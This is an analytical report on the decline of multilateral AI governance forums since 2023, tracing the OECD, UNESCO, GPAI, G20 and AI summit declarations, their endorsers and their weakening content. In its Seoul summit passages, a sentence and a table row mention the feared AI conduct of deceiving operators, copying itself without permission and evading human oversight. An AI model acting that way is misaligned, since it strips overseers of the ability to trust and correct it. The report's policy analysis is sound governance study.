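# The erosion of multilateral AI forums since 2023: the OECD, UNESCO, the G20, the AI summits and the Global Partnership on AI

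## The forums and how decline can be measured

Since 2019 governments have used a handful of international forums to agree on principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G20, the United Nations agency UNESCO, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and a series of AI summits that began in England in November 2023. The principles are broad and not legally binding.

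Observers disagree about how these forums have fared since 2023. The London policy institute Chatham House finds that no multilateral body has yet made substantial progress on governing AI worldwide. It blames rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions and spending cuts, and notes that groups of states now form around shared economic interests instead of shared principles. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, an essay for the Brookings Institution in Washington, argue that having many forums is a strength because the others can continue if one fails. Their essay came out just before the Paris summit of February 2025 issued its statement without American or British support. Judging between the two views requires knowing what the forums are and what would count as decline.

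A multilateral forum is a standing or recurring meeting of many governments that follows agreed rules of membership and decision. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate under general principles that apply to a whole class of actions. A minilateral group is a small group of governments that choose one another for a limited purpose. The AI forums produce soft law, meaning principles, declarations and codes that states endorse without binding themselves legally. An endorsement is a government's formal support for such a text, with or without a signature.

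### The forums

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. On 22 May 2019 its governing Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first AI standard agreed between governments. The Recommendation, known as the OECD AI Principles, contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The recommendations include funding research and preparing workers for a changing labour market. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 to make clear that it covers generative AI, and in May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, on people's ability to override or shut down a harmful system, and on the environment.

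Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the principles. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six partner countries. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. The principles are an OECD recommendation, a modest political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet. An OECD committee, rather than the states, must report on progress, and its next report is not due until 2029.

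The OECD has a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares meetings and follows up on decisions. Members pay for it mainly through assessed contributions, the membership fees that each state owes under an agreed scale. The OECD's *Member countries budget contributions* puts the American share of the main budget at 18.3% in 2023, more than twice that of Japan, the next largest payer. States may also make voluntary contributions, often for a named project. When support weakens, a government can end a voluntary contribution without breaking any obligation, but an assessed contribution that is due and unpaid becomes arrears. The Better World Campaign's *UN explained budget* describes the same obligation for every member of the United Nations.

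The G20 is a much looser group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for about 85% of the world's economic output. According to the G20 website, it has no permanent secretariat or staff. A different country takes the presidency each year and sets the agenda in consultation with the others, so the attention a subject gets can depend on the host. Members decide by consensus.

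In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, G20 ministers reproduced the OECD's text almost word for word as the G20 AI Principles, which their statement calls non-binding. In the statement's annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations, which set out what governments should do. "Takes note of" is a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without approving it. The G20 therefore extended the OECD's principles to China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members, but did not endorse the recommendations.

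UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of the five. Its General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. UNESCO reports that all 193 members adopted it by acclamation, which means without a formal vote. But Natorski describes how Russia and Iran resisted the text during the negotiations because they wanted to leave AI rules to each state. The printed version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers eleven policy areas, including gender, culture and health, and has a chapter on monitoring. Member states apply all of it "on a voluntary basis". Like the OECD, UNESCO is funded by assessed contributions and additional voluntary ones.

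The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) lists it as an observer at the talks, alongside the Holy See. The US absence from the broadest of the founding texts therefore predates the troubles of recent years.

GPAI began in 2020 with fifteen founding members so that governments and outside experts could work on joint projects, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 member countries and the European Union. The members include every OECD country and eight others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Government delegates meet twice a year and decide by consensus, including on whom to admit, and ministers meet separately as a Council. The OECD's core budget covers most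 of the cost, and members from outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year. New members must adhere to the OECD principles, show a record of promoting responsible AI and be able to nominate experts. Members face no penalty for ignoring what the partnership publishes.

The AI summits fit the definition of a multilateral forum only loosely. They recur but have no fixed membership, no dues and no secretariat of their own. The host government prepares the meeting and decides whom to invite. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) counts 28 participants at Bletchley Park, all of which signed its declaration, and the same 28 at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Paris summit in 2025 drew more than 60 endorsements. Because each host starts almost afresh, nobody is permanently responsible for checking what governments did about the previous declaration.

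Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none in charge of the others. The overlap can be productive. Kerry and colleagues trace how an idea Japan raised in 2016 at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, became an OECD study, then the OECD principles, and then the G20 principles. Overlap also allows forum shopping, in which a government picks the institution most likely to give it the result it wants. States form a bloc when they stop sharing institutions and gather around one leading power, with rules or benefits that do not extend to outsiders.

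### Why 2023 is the baseline

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI had moved from a specialist topic to a concern of heads of government. The G7 started its Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and Britain convened the first AI summit. Speakers at the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI twice in 2017 and in about 39 speeches in 2023, by Natorski's count. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists more than thirty initiatives by groupings including the African Union and GPAI, and only the G20's 2019 endorsement dates from before June 2023. A list drawn up in 2025 will lean towards recent events, but that is unlikely to explain all of the clustering.

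Starting from 2023 has a drawback. Attention was unusually high that year, so a forum that has slipped since then may only have returned to normal. Figures from the founding years help check for this. The OECD principles have gained five adherents since 2019, and GPAI has tripled its membership since 2020, with about half of the growth coming from the merger. GPAI also had problems in 2023, when its members failed to agree on new terms for hosting its secretariat (GPAI, 2024).

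### Four measures of a forum's health

The political scientists Debre and Dijkstra (2023), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, distinguish absolute from relative decline. Absolute decline is a fall in the number of organisations and in their authority, membership and output. Relative decline means falling behind others that have grown, which can happen even to a forum that has kept everything it had. AI forums had little authority from the start, so four measures are more practical for them.

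Participation covers who belongs, who attends and at what rank, and who endorses the result. Who endorses matters more than how many do, since for rules on the most advanced AI, thirty endorsements that include the United States matter more than sixty that don't. Money covers assessed contributions, whether they arrive on time, and voluntary contributions. Content covers whether a new declaration contains anything more specific than the last one, or whether its wording has weakened, for example from "supports" to "takes note of".

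Follow-through is what governments do afterwards, in laws, budgets and reports. It matters most and is the hardest to measure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that in domestic policy, organisations face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, and that mandates and budgets determine whether anyone can carry out a commitment. Both points also apply to commitments between states.

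These measures can move in opposite directions. When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, they welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and took their arrival as proof of the partnership's "growing relevance", according to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026). The meeting ended with that summary, whereas the two meetings of 2024, in New Delhi and Belgrade, had each ended in a declaration. The plan for the merger had also foreseen that the Council would adopt a statement or declaration every year. A declaration needs the agreement of all members, but chairs can issue a summary on their own authority. Growth may even have made agreement harder, since every extra member of a consensus body is one more government that can object. One meeting is too little to establish a trend, but a count of members alone would miss this change.

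### Decline, stalling, absorption and migration

Low readings can also come from different situations. Debre and Dijkstra adopt a dictionary definition of decline, a "gradual and continuous loss of strength, numbers, quality, or value", so one failed summit does not count. A forum stalls when it keeps meeting but produces no new commitments or follow-up. It is absorbed when it ends as a separate body and its work continues inside another. A task migrates when states move it from one forum to another and leave the old forum in place, perhaps with less to do.

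The political scientist Julia Gray offers a related scheme in a policy brief for the United Nations University (2026). It sorts organisations into life, stagnation, change, and decline or death, according to how often they meet and how much they produce. Gray recommends comparing an organisation with its own past instead of relying on a general impression of crisis. This is good advice for AI forums too, but they should also be compared with one another, because studying each one separately can miss work that has moved between them.

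A fall in fees need not mean a collapse in support, as GPAI showed in 2024. Members had been paying EUR 54,000 a year towards its secretariat, and the merger plan cut the fee to EUR 20,000 for countries outside the OECD. The plan explained that one secretariat would replace two overlapping ones and that the OECD's core budget would bear most of the cost. Telling absorption or migration from decline therefore requires following the task as well as the institution. If the work continues elsewhere with comparable money and members, cooperation has not shrunk, even though the forum has lost its place. The change counts as decline when several measures fall for several years and no other body takes up the work.

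### What each kind of evidence can show

Official records give exact dates, membership and wording, but the forums write them and tend to describe every meeting as a success. Budgets show what governments will pay for, although they appear late and an organisation's total seldom shows how much goes to AI. Evidence on implementation is plentiful but weak. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* cites more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions by May 2023, but the OECD stocktake of that year relies on what governments reported, and many governments would have acted even if no forum had issued principles. Membership data show who has joined or left, though not whether it matters. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one in six withdrawals precedes the death of the organisation,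 but argues that a single departure is unlikely to cause it. Statistics on older international organisations indicate how often troubled bodies recover, although most of those organisations had treaties and staff, which the G20 and the AI summits lack. Theory can explain why states might stay divided, and expert forecasts can estimate how likely that is, but neither can establish what has already happened.

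## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits are the youngest of the five forums and the easiest to compare over time, because each has ended with a published text and a list of the governments that endorsed it. Summits were held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland will host a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one. Over the same period, the texts lost almost all their specific content about dangerous AI models.

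### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Attendance was limited to 100 people from 30 countries, chosen mainly for their advanced AI capabilities, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as endorsers, including the United States and China. None of the governments present refused to endorse it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop domestic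 policies that reflect them, and to meet again in 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was not in this group. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, so the summits had a core group without China from the beginning.

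South Korea and Britain chaired the Seoul summit together and widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity". Ministers from a larger group met on 22 May 2024, the day after the leaders. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the ministers' statement, which appears in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley Park, are missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The published texts contain no explanation for the absence of China, which signed again in Paris.

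The Seoul ministers made the most precise promise of the series. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model would pose a severe risk without measures to reduce it, and they wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the main result of the meeting. AI companies also made their own safety commitments in Seoul.

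### Paris and the two refusals

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted instead to present AI as an opportunity and attract investment, and CSIS reports that France announced commitments of more than EUR 109 billion. The meeting was also far larger, with over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. CSIS notes that its size made consensus much harder to reach.

The final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts differ by one or two. The signatories launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. They also recognised the need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and reaffirmed an earlier commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

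The United States and Britain did not sign. Four other Bletchley signatories, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, are also missing from the Canadian list, although this does not prove that they refused.

Washington gave no official reason for its refusal, Agence Europe reported. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech fits that account. After saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, Associated Press) describes the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to limit AI's risks. But the French hosts had already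 moved the summit away from risk and towards investment, a change that CSIS says the Trump administration clearly agreed with. The amount of safety language in the statement is therefore unlikely to explain the refusal.

Britain gave reasons for not signing, which the minister Twycross (2025) repeated five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. The government agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, which Downing Street denied, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved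 opportunities to work with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the text.

Britain's official reasons are harder to accept as a full explanation because, a year after Paris, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains less about global governance and nothing about national security. Its concerns about the Paris text may have been real, but it can't have required every declaration to address them.

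### Who endorsed the New Delhi text

India wanted its summit to be about access to AI and its benefits for development. The summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, and hundreds of thousands of people attended, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

Published figures differ because the number of endorsers rose for several days after the meeting. The National (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when India announced the declaration on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

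The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the New Delhi text. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only members of the original Bletchley group that did not, and it is unclear whether they refused or did not respond. Seven countries had signed in Paris but did not endorse the New Delhi text: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican.

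| Countries endorsing | Bletchley Park | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Outside the European Union | 22 | 22 | 31 | 63 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Paris widened participation in the summits less than the totals suggest. Of the 34 countries that endorsed a summit text for the first time there, 21 were members of the European Union, which had already signed in its own right at Bletchley Park. New Delhi, which also added 34 countries, widened participation more. Thirty of its new countries are in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific.

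The United States backed the New Delhi declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led its delegation, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The economist Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, sees a consistent policy in this. In Nawar's view, Washington rejected the Paris statement because it could have led to rules above the national level, and accepted the New Delhi text because it asked only for voluntary coordination. Brookings (2026) similarly concludes that the Trump administration may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

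That explanation needs one correction, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The two texts differ more clearly in what they refer to. In Paris, governments cited many international bodies and agreements, including UNESCO, the OECD, the G20 and the UN's Global Digital Compact, and mentioned human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainability. The New Delhi declaration contains none of this. It refers only to "existing international and other initiatives", twice mentions respect for national sovereignty or national laws, and treats environmental concerns as a matter of energy efficiency. Everything the United States reportedly disliked in Paris was gone or much milder.

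India had prepared this text before the summit. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. American delegates therefore did not need to change the text in New Delhi, although the draft does not show whether India had already adjusted the wording to suit them.

Washington also had commercial reasons to support the summit. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) rejects global governance and offers to supply allies with "sovereign" AI technology. Brookings describes this as a campaign to export American chips, cloud services and models. The United States gave up nothing by signing a friendly host's declaration, and doing so may have helped sales.

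Attendance was less impressive than the list of endorsers. The United States had sent its vice president to Paris but sent an adviser to New Delhi. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. Both countries endorsed the text, but neither put much political effort into the meeting.

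### The four declarations compared

The Seoul column below uses the ministers' statement, which had more endorsers than the leaders' declaration and more detail on risk.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks from advanced models | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None; the only named risk is to "information integrity" | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear |
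| Testing | Developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility", including for safety testing | Shared testing guidelines and "credible external evaluations" | Nothing on testing models | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Binding duties | None | None new; recalls existing weapons treaties | None | None; "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Follow-up | Support for a research network; another summit in 2024 | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Observatories on energy and jobs; the UN dialogue and panel | Voluntary platforms and guides, without dates |

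Governments took on no legal duties at any of the summits, but how much they were willing to describe and promise changed over the series. At Bletchley Park they named a danger and put most of the responsibility on developers. In Seoul they went further by recognising their own role in setting up national frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models and by describing the behaviour that worried them, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission.

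The retreat happened between Seoul and Paris. Ministers at Seoul had aimed to have proposals for thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. In its one paragraph on safety, governments "commend" the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, but do not report what became of the work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

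The New Delhi declaration is weaker still. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages, and not once in the Bletchley Declaration. Governments "take note of" seven initiatives and guides, the phrase the G20 used in 2019 to avoid endorsing the OECD's recommendations. They did not formally adopt even the charter on wider access to AI, although access was the host's main subject. The declaration covers more topics than any of its predecessors, but on most of them it only records that a voluntary project exists.

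### Whether safety was dropped or the agenda widened

According to Brookings, the New Delhi summit shifted the focus away from "AI safety" and towards spreading AI and using it for development. Some observers think this abandons safety, while others see a deliberate effort to include countries that have no frontier AI companies and are more worried about being left behind.

There is good evidence for the second view. In many countries, a farmer's access to AI services or a government's access to computing power matters more than the behaviour of models built in California. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News that it was good for the world if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). Participation has also widened in a series that began with a meeting of selected countries.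 African endorsers rose from three to twelve, and those from Latin America and the Caribbean from two to thirteen.

But governments did not have to remove severe risks from the agenda in order to widen it. The Bletchley Declaration has passages on development and the digital divide as well as a warning about catastrophic harm, and Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria and Indonesia signed it. The ministers in Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety and still produced the most detailed text on severe risks. The timing doesn't fit this explanation either, because the language on severe risks disappeared in Paris, where most new endorsers were European, a year before the large group of developing countries joined.

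Changed priorities in the most influential countries explain the timing better. France used its summit to seek investment, and the United States had a new administration that wanted to discuss opportunity. In New Delhi, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, credited Vance's Paris speech with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". American officials openly wanted this change. India's agenda then made it easier to continue the shift, because a text about access and skills could satisfy the United States, China and dozens of smaller states.

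Safety had lost its place in the statements that heads of government endorse, but governments had not stopped working on it altogether, and some of the technical work continued elsewhere. The New Delhi declaration has a section on "secure and trusted AI" and mentions a collection of testing tools that could be useful to countries that have none. In Paris, researchers and campaigners discussed loss of human control at side events.

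The wider agenda also made progress harder for those who wanted rules. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works on technology and human rights, found the discussions so broad and fragmented that it was difficult to build a coalition around any practical proposal. Global Partners Digital wants stronger governance, however, and governments seeking partners for infrastructure or training may have found the variety useful. The more than 100 countries in New Delhi could benefit from the summit without agreeing on a next step.

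### The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes

The most durable result of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it poses and how well people can manage them. The countries at Bletchley Park mandated the report, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, the first full edition came out a week before Paris, and the second appeared in early February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The second edition found that the evidence for several risks had grown and that methods for managing them were improving but insufficient.

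More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* and had full control over its content, according to the report (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and 29 countries, including China, each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out.

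Supporting the report would not have committed Washington to any rules. According to the report, panel members gave only technical feedback, and neither the report nor the panel endorses a particular policy (Bengio, 2026). The refusal therefore suggests that the administration was distancing itself from AI safety as a topic, or from international bodies that deal with it, and not only from regulation. About two weeks later, the administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention the report.

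The report survived the loss of its most important government supporter because producing it does not require the summit countries to agree. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is part of the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This arrangement has kept three versions on schedule, but it also makes the report dependent on the British government's continued support.

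The other lasting product is a network of national AI safety institutes, which are public or government-backed bodies that test advanced models, carry out research or write guidance. In an annex to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of the ten countries and the European Union said they aimed to build an international network among "key partners". They wanted the institutes to make their testing methods compatible, create data sets and evaluations together, and share information about models' abilities and risks, and they also mentioned monitoring safety incidents. Because they were acting as a smaller group, they did not need the consent of China or the remaining Bletchley signatories.

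The language around the institutes changed within a year. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS reported widespread rumours during the summit that the American institute would also drop "safety" from its name. China answered calls for a Chinese safety institute by announcing a new body, which works differently from the American and British ones. A new name shows which word governments now prefer for the work, but little about what an institute does every day. The renamed British institute still houses the staff of a report with "safety" in its title.

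The network has less political support than it did in 2024. Heads of government issued its founding text and promised to report progress and coordinate their priorities, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the network. When leaders stop mentioning a project they set up, officials find it harder to defend its budget or ask other governments for results. The institutes can still cooperate without being named in a communiqué, and their technical staff may prefer to work that way.

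### Continuity without a secretariat

The missing Seoul thresholds show the effect of having no permanent secretariat. A secretariat would have kept a list of what the ministers had promised, asked each government for a contribution and put the unfinished work on the Paris agenda. Instead, France took over as host nine months later, with other priorities and no obligation to continue a task that South Korea and Britain had organised.

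The New Delhi declaration also does not mention the French initiatives launched in Paris, the public-interest platform and the observatories, and none of its own projects has a deadline. India introduced several new platforms, a charter and sets of guiding principles. If Switzerland does the same, the number of initiatives will keep rising and it will still be unclear who is responsible for them.

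Even the next meeting has become less certain. The Bletchley signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the Seoul leaders looked forward to a third meeting in France. The Paris statement lists several coming events, including the World AI Conference in China and a summit in Kigali, but not the one in India. The New Delhi declaration names no successor. Natorski describes new frameworks devoted only to AI as ad hoc, and draws on a definition that uses regular routines to distinguish multilateral cooperation from looser groupings. By that standard, the summits have become less multilateral since 2024, even though their attendance has grown.

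Rotating the host has advantages. India could put development first, which Britain and South Korea had not done, and there was no permanent staff to oppose it. The G20 also rotates its hosts, but its members know they will meet the same governments again, whereas governments at the AI summits have little reason to expect questions about old promises.

Most suggestions for fixing this would move unfinished work to other forums instead of giving the summits their own office. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the series. They preferred to concentrate on GPAI and the UN's Global Digital Compact and new scientific panel. Moving the work would give it staff and procedures, but the United States is less willing to cooperate in those forums.

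Global Partners Digital would keep the summits as one venue among several. It wants governments and campaigners to choose a few achievable tasks for the next two years, such as limits on certain uses of AI, guidelines on transparency and common standards for reporting incidents. It suggests that "middle powers" could lead, and lists the OECD, the G7, technical standards bodies, the UN dialogue and the Swiss summit as possible venues. A shorter list of tasks would help, because the report on AI safety has lasted partly because it has one purpose. But a coalition still needs someone to keep records and chase late contributions between meetings, and Global Partners Digital does not specify who would do this.

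The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the Swiss minister Albert Rösti has said that AI governance must put people at the centre and involve more than governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He was speaking in Geneva in July 2026 at the first meeting of the UN dialogue that governments had supported in Paris. The Swiss government settled the broad outlines of its summit the following month, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

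The Geneva summit will take place sixteen months after the one in New Delhi. The earlier gaps were about six months, nine months and a year, so each has been longer than the last. A longer gap gives the host more time to prepare and could give governments time to carry out what they have announced.

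## The G20 from Osaka to Miami

Like the AI summits, the G20 has no permanent staff, but it has a fixed membership and plans its hosts well ahead. After the United States in 2026, Britain will host in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, according to the IISD, a sustainable development research institute. Since the 2019 Osaka summit, what members have agreed about AI has depended heavily on which country held the presidency.

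### How a host shapes the agenda

The host government does much of what a secretariat would do elsewhere. It picks the themes, sets up working groups, chairs the meetings and sends the invitations. Finance ministers and central bank governors negotiate on one track, and the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, handle most other subjects on a second. The two tracks produce most of the final declaration, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026). Businesses, think tanks and campaigners send recommendations through "engagement groups".

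The G20's continuity comes mainly from the "troika" of previous, current and next hosts. Sidiropoulos (2025), who heads the South African Institute of International Affairs, writes in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* that each presidency has traditionally built on the results of earlier ones. This is just a custom, and it works only if three governments that did not choose one another are willing to cooperate.

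The G20 decides by consensus, so any member government can block a text the host wants. The host has much more freedom over what members discuss. It can add a task force to broaden the agenda or stop convening groups to narrow it.

For years, countries hosting the G20 mostly added subjects to its agenda. *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise*, a paper by Rieck Moncayo and Rischbieter for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, credits the G20 with fast, coordinated action in the 2008 financial crisis. It finds that the group's range of topics then grew to cover almost every field of global policy, while its decisions often became vague and had no effect. According to Sidiropoulos, a review by South Africa in 2025 similarly found that members failed to carry out commitments when there was no immediate crisis, and that the longer agenda had made the group less focused. Some of the G20's weakness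 is therefore older than the current dispute with Washington.

### AI for development, 2023 to 2025

Emerging economies held the G20 presidency for four years in a row before the United States took over. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) calls the agenda they set unprecedented. India, Brazil and South Africa, the hosts from 2023 to 2025, had similar priorities on technology. Participants in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion* identified these as internet access for all, shared public digital systems and AI governance.

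Brazil treated AI as a development issue. At the digital ministers' meeting Brazil hosted in Maceió in September 2024, the G20 (2024) discussed AI under the heading of "inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction", alongside internet access and the reliability of online information.

South Africa went further and created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. In the declaration from the Johannesburg summit of 22 and 23 November 2025, the G20 reaffirmed its 2019 principles and named a dozen issues that "must be addressed" for AI to be safe and trustworthy, including human rights, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy. The leaders recognised a role for the United Nations in AI cooperation and welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for the G20 and the African Union. They also called for African countries to have better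 access to computing power, training and data.

Little of this was concrete. The leaders did not say how members should address any of the dozen matters, and the African initiative relies on voluntary contributions of money and expertise. They only "note" a new UNESCO facility that helps countries write AI policies. But the text covered both the dangers of AI and unequal access to it, which the AI summits had handled one at a time.

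### Johannesburg without the United States

The United States took little part in South Africa's presidency and sent nobody to the summit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio skipped the foreign ministers' meeting earlier in the year and dismissed the theme, "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability", as a euphemism for diversity policy and climate change. President Trump also repeated a false claim that South Africa was committing genocide against white farmers. AI does not seem to have been a reason for the boycott.

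Envoys of the other members drew up the declaration the day before the summit, and the leaders adopted it on the first day. According to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* (2025), a White House official called this "shameful", and a spokesperson for South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, replied that the text "can't be renegotiated". Ramaphosa spoke of "overwhelming consensus", but allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) reported that Argentina, whose president is an ally of Trump, opposed the declaration.

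The leaders of China, Russia, Mexico and Argentina also stayed away, but their governments took part. Washington asked at the last minute to send a chargé d'affaires, a diplomat who stands in for an ambassador, to accept the presidency at the closing ceremony. Ramaphosa refused, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the two governments completed the handover a few days later at a low-key event.

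Sidiropoulos takes the declaration as proof that a government cannot veto the G20's work by staying away. Chatham House, in *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025), judges that without the United States the summit and its declaration landed "with minimal effect". Both can be right, because the remaining members still issued a declaration despite the boycott, but they agreed on human oversight of AI and the role of the UN without the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers.

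### The American presidency

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and promised to return the group to its "core mission" of economic growth. It dropped climate change, debt, development and inequality as themes. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists the three remaining themes as less regulation, affordable energy and new technologies.

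Washington also scaled back the G20's structure. The Global Summitry Project found that four working groups, on trade, growth and deregulation, innovation, and energy, appeared to have replaced the many separate ones. The United States recognised only one engagement group, the one for business. Forty-two countries had sent delegations to Johannesburg, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the G20 had become "the G100". By December he was saying, "We have whittled down the G20 back to basics," Devex reported. Diplomatic sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said the United States had hollowed out the agenda.

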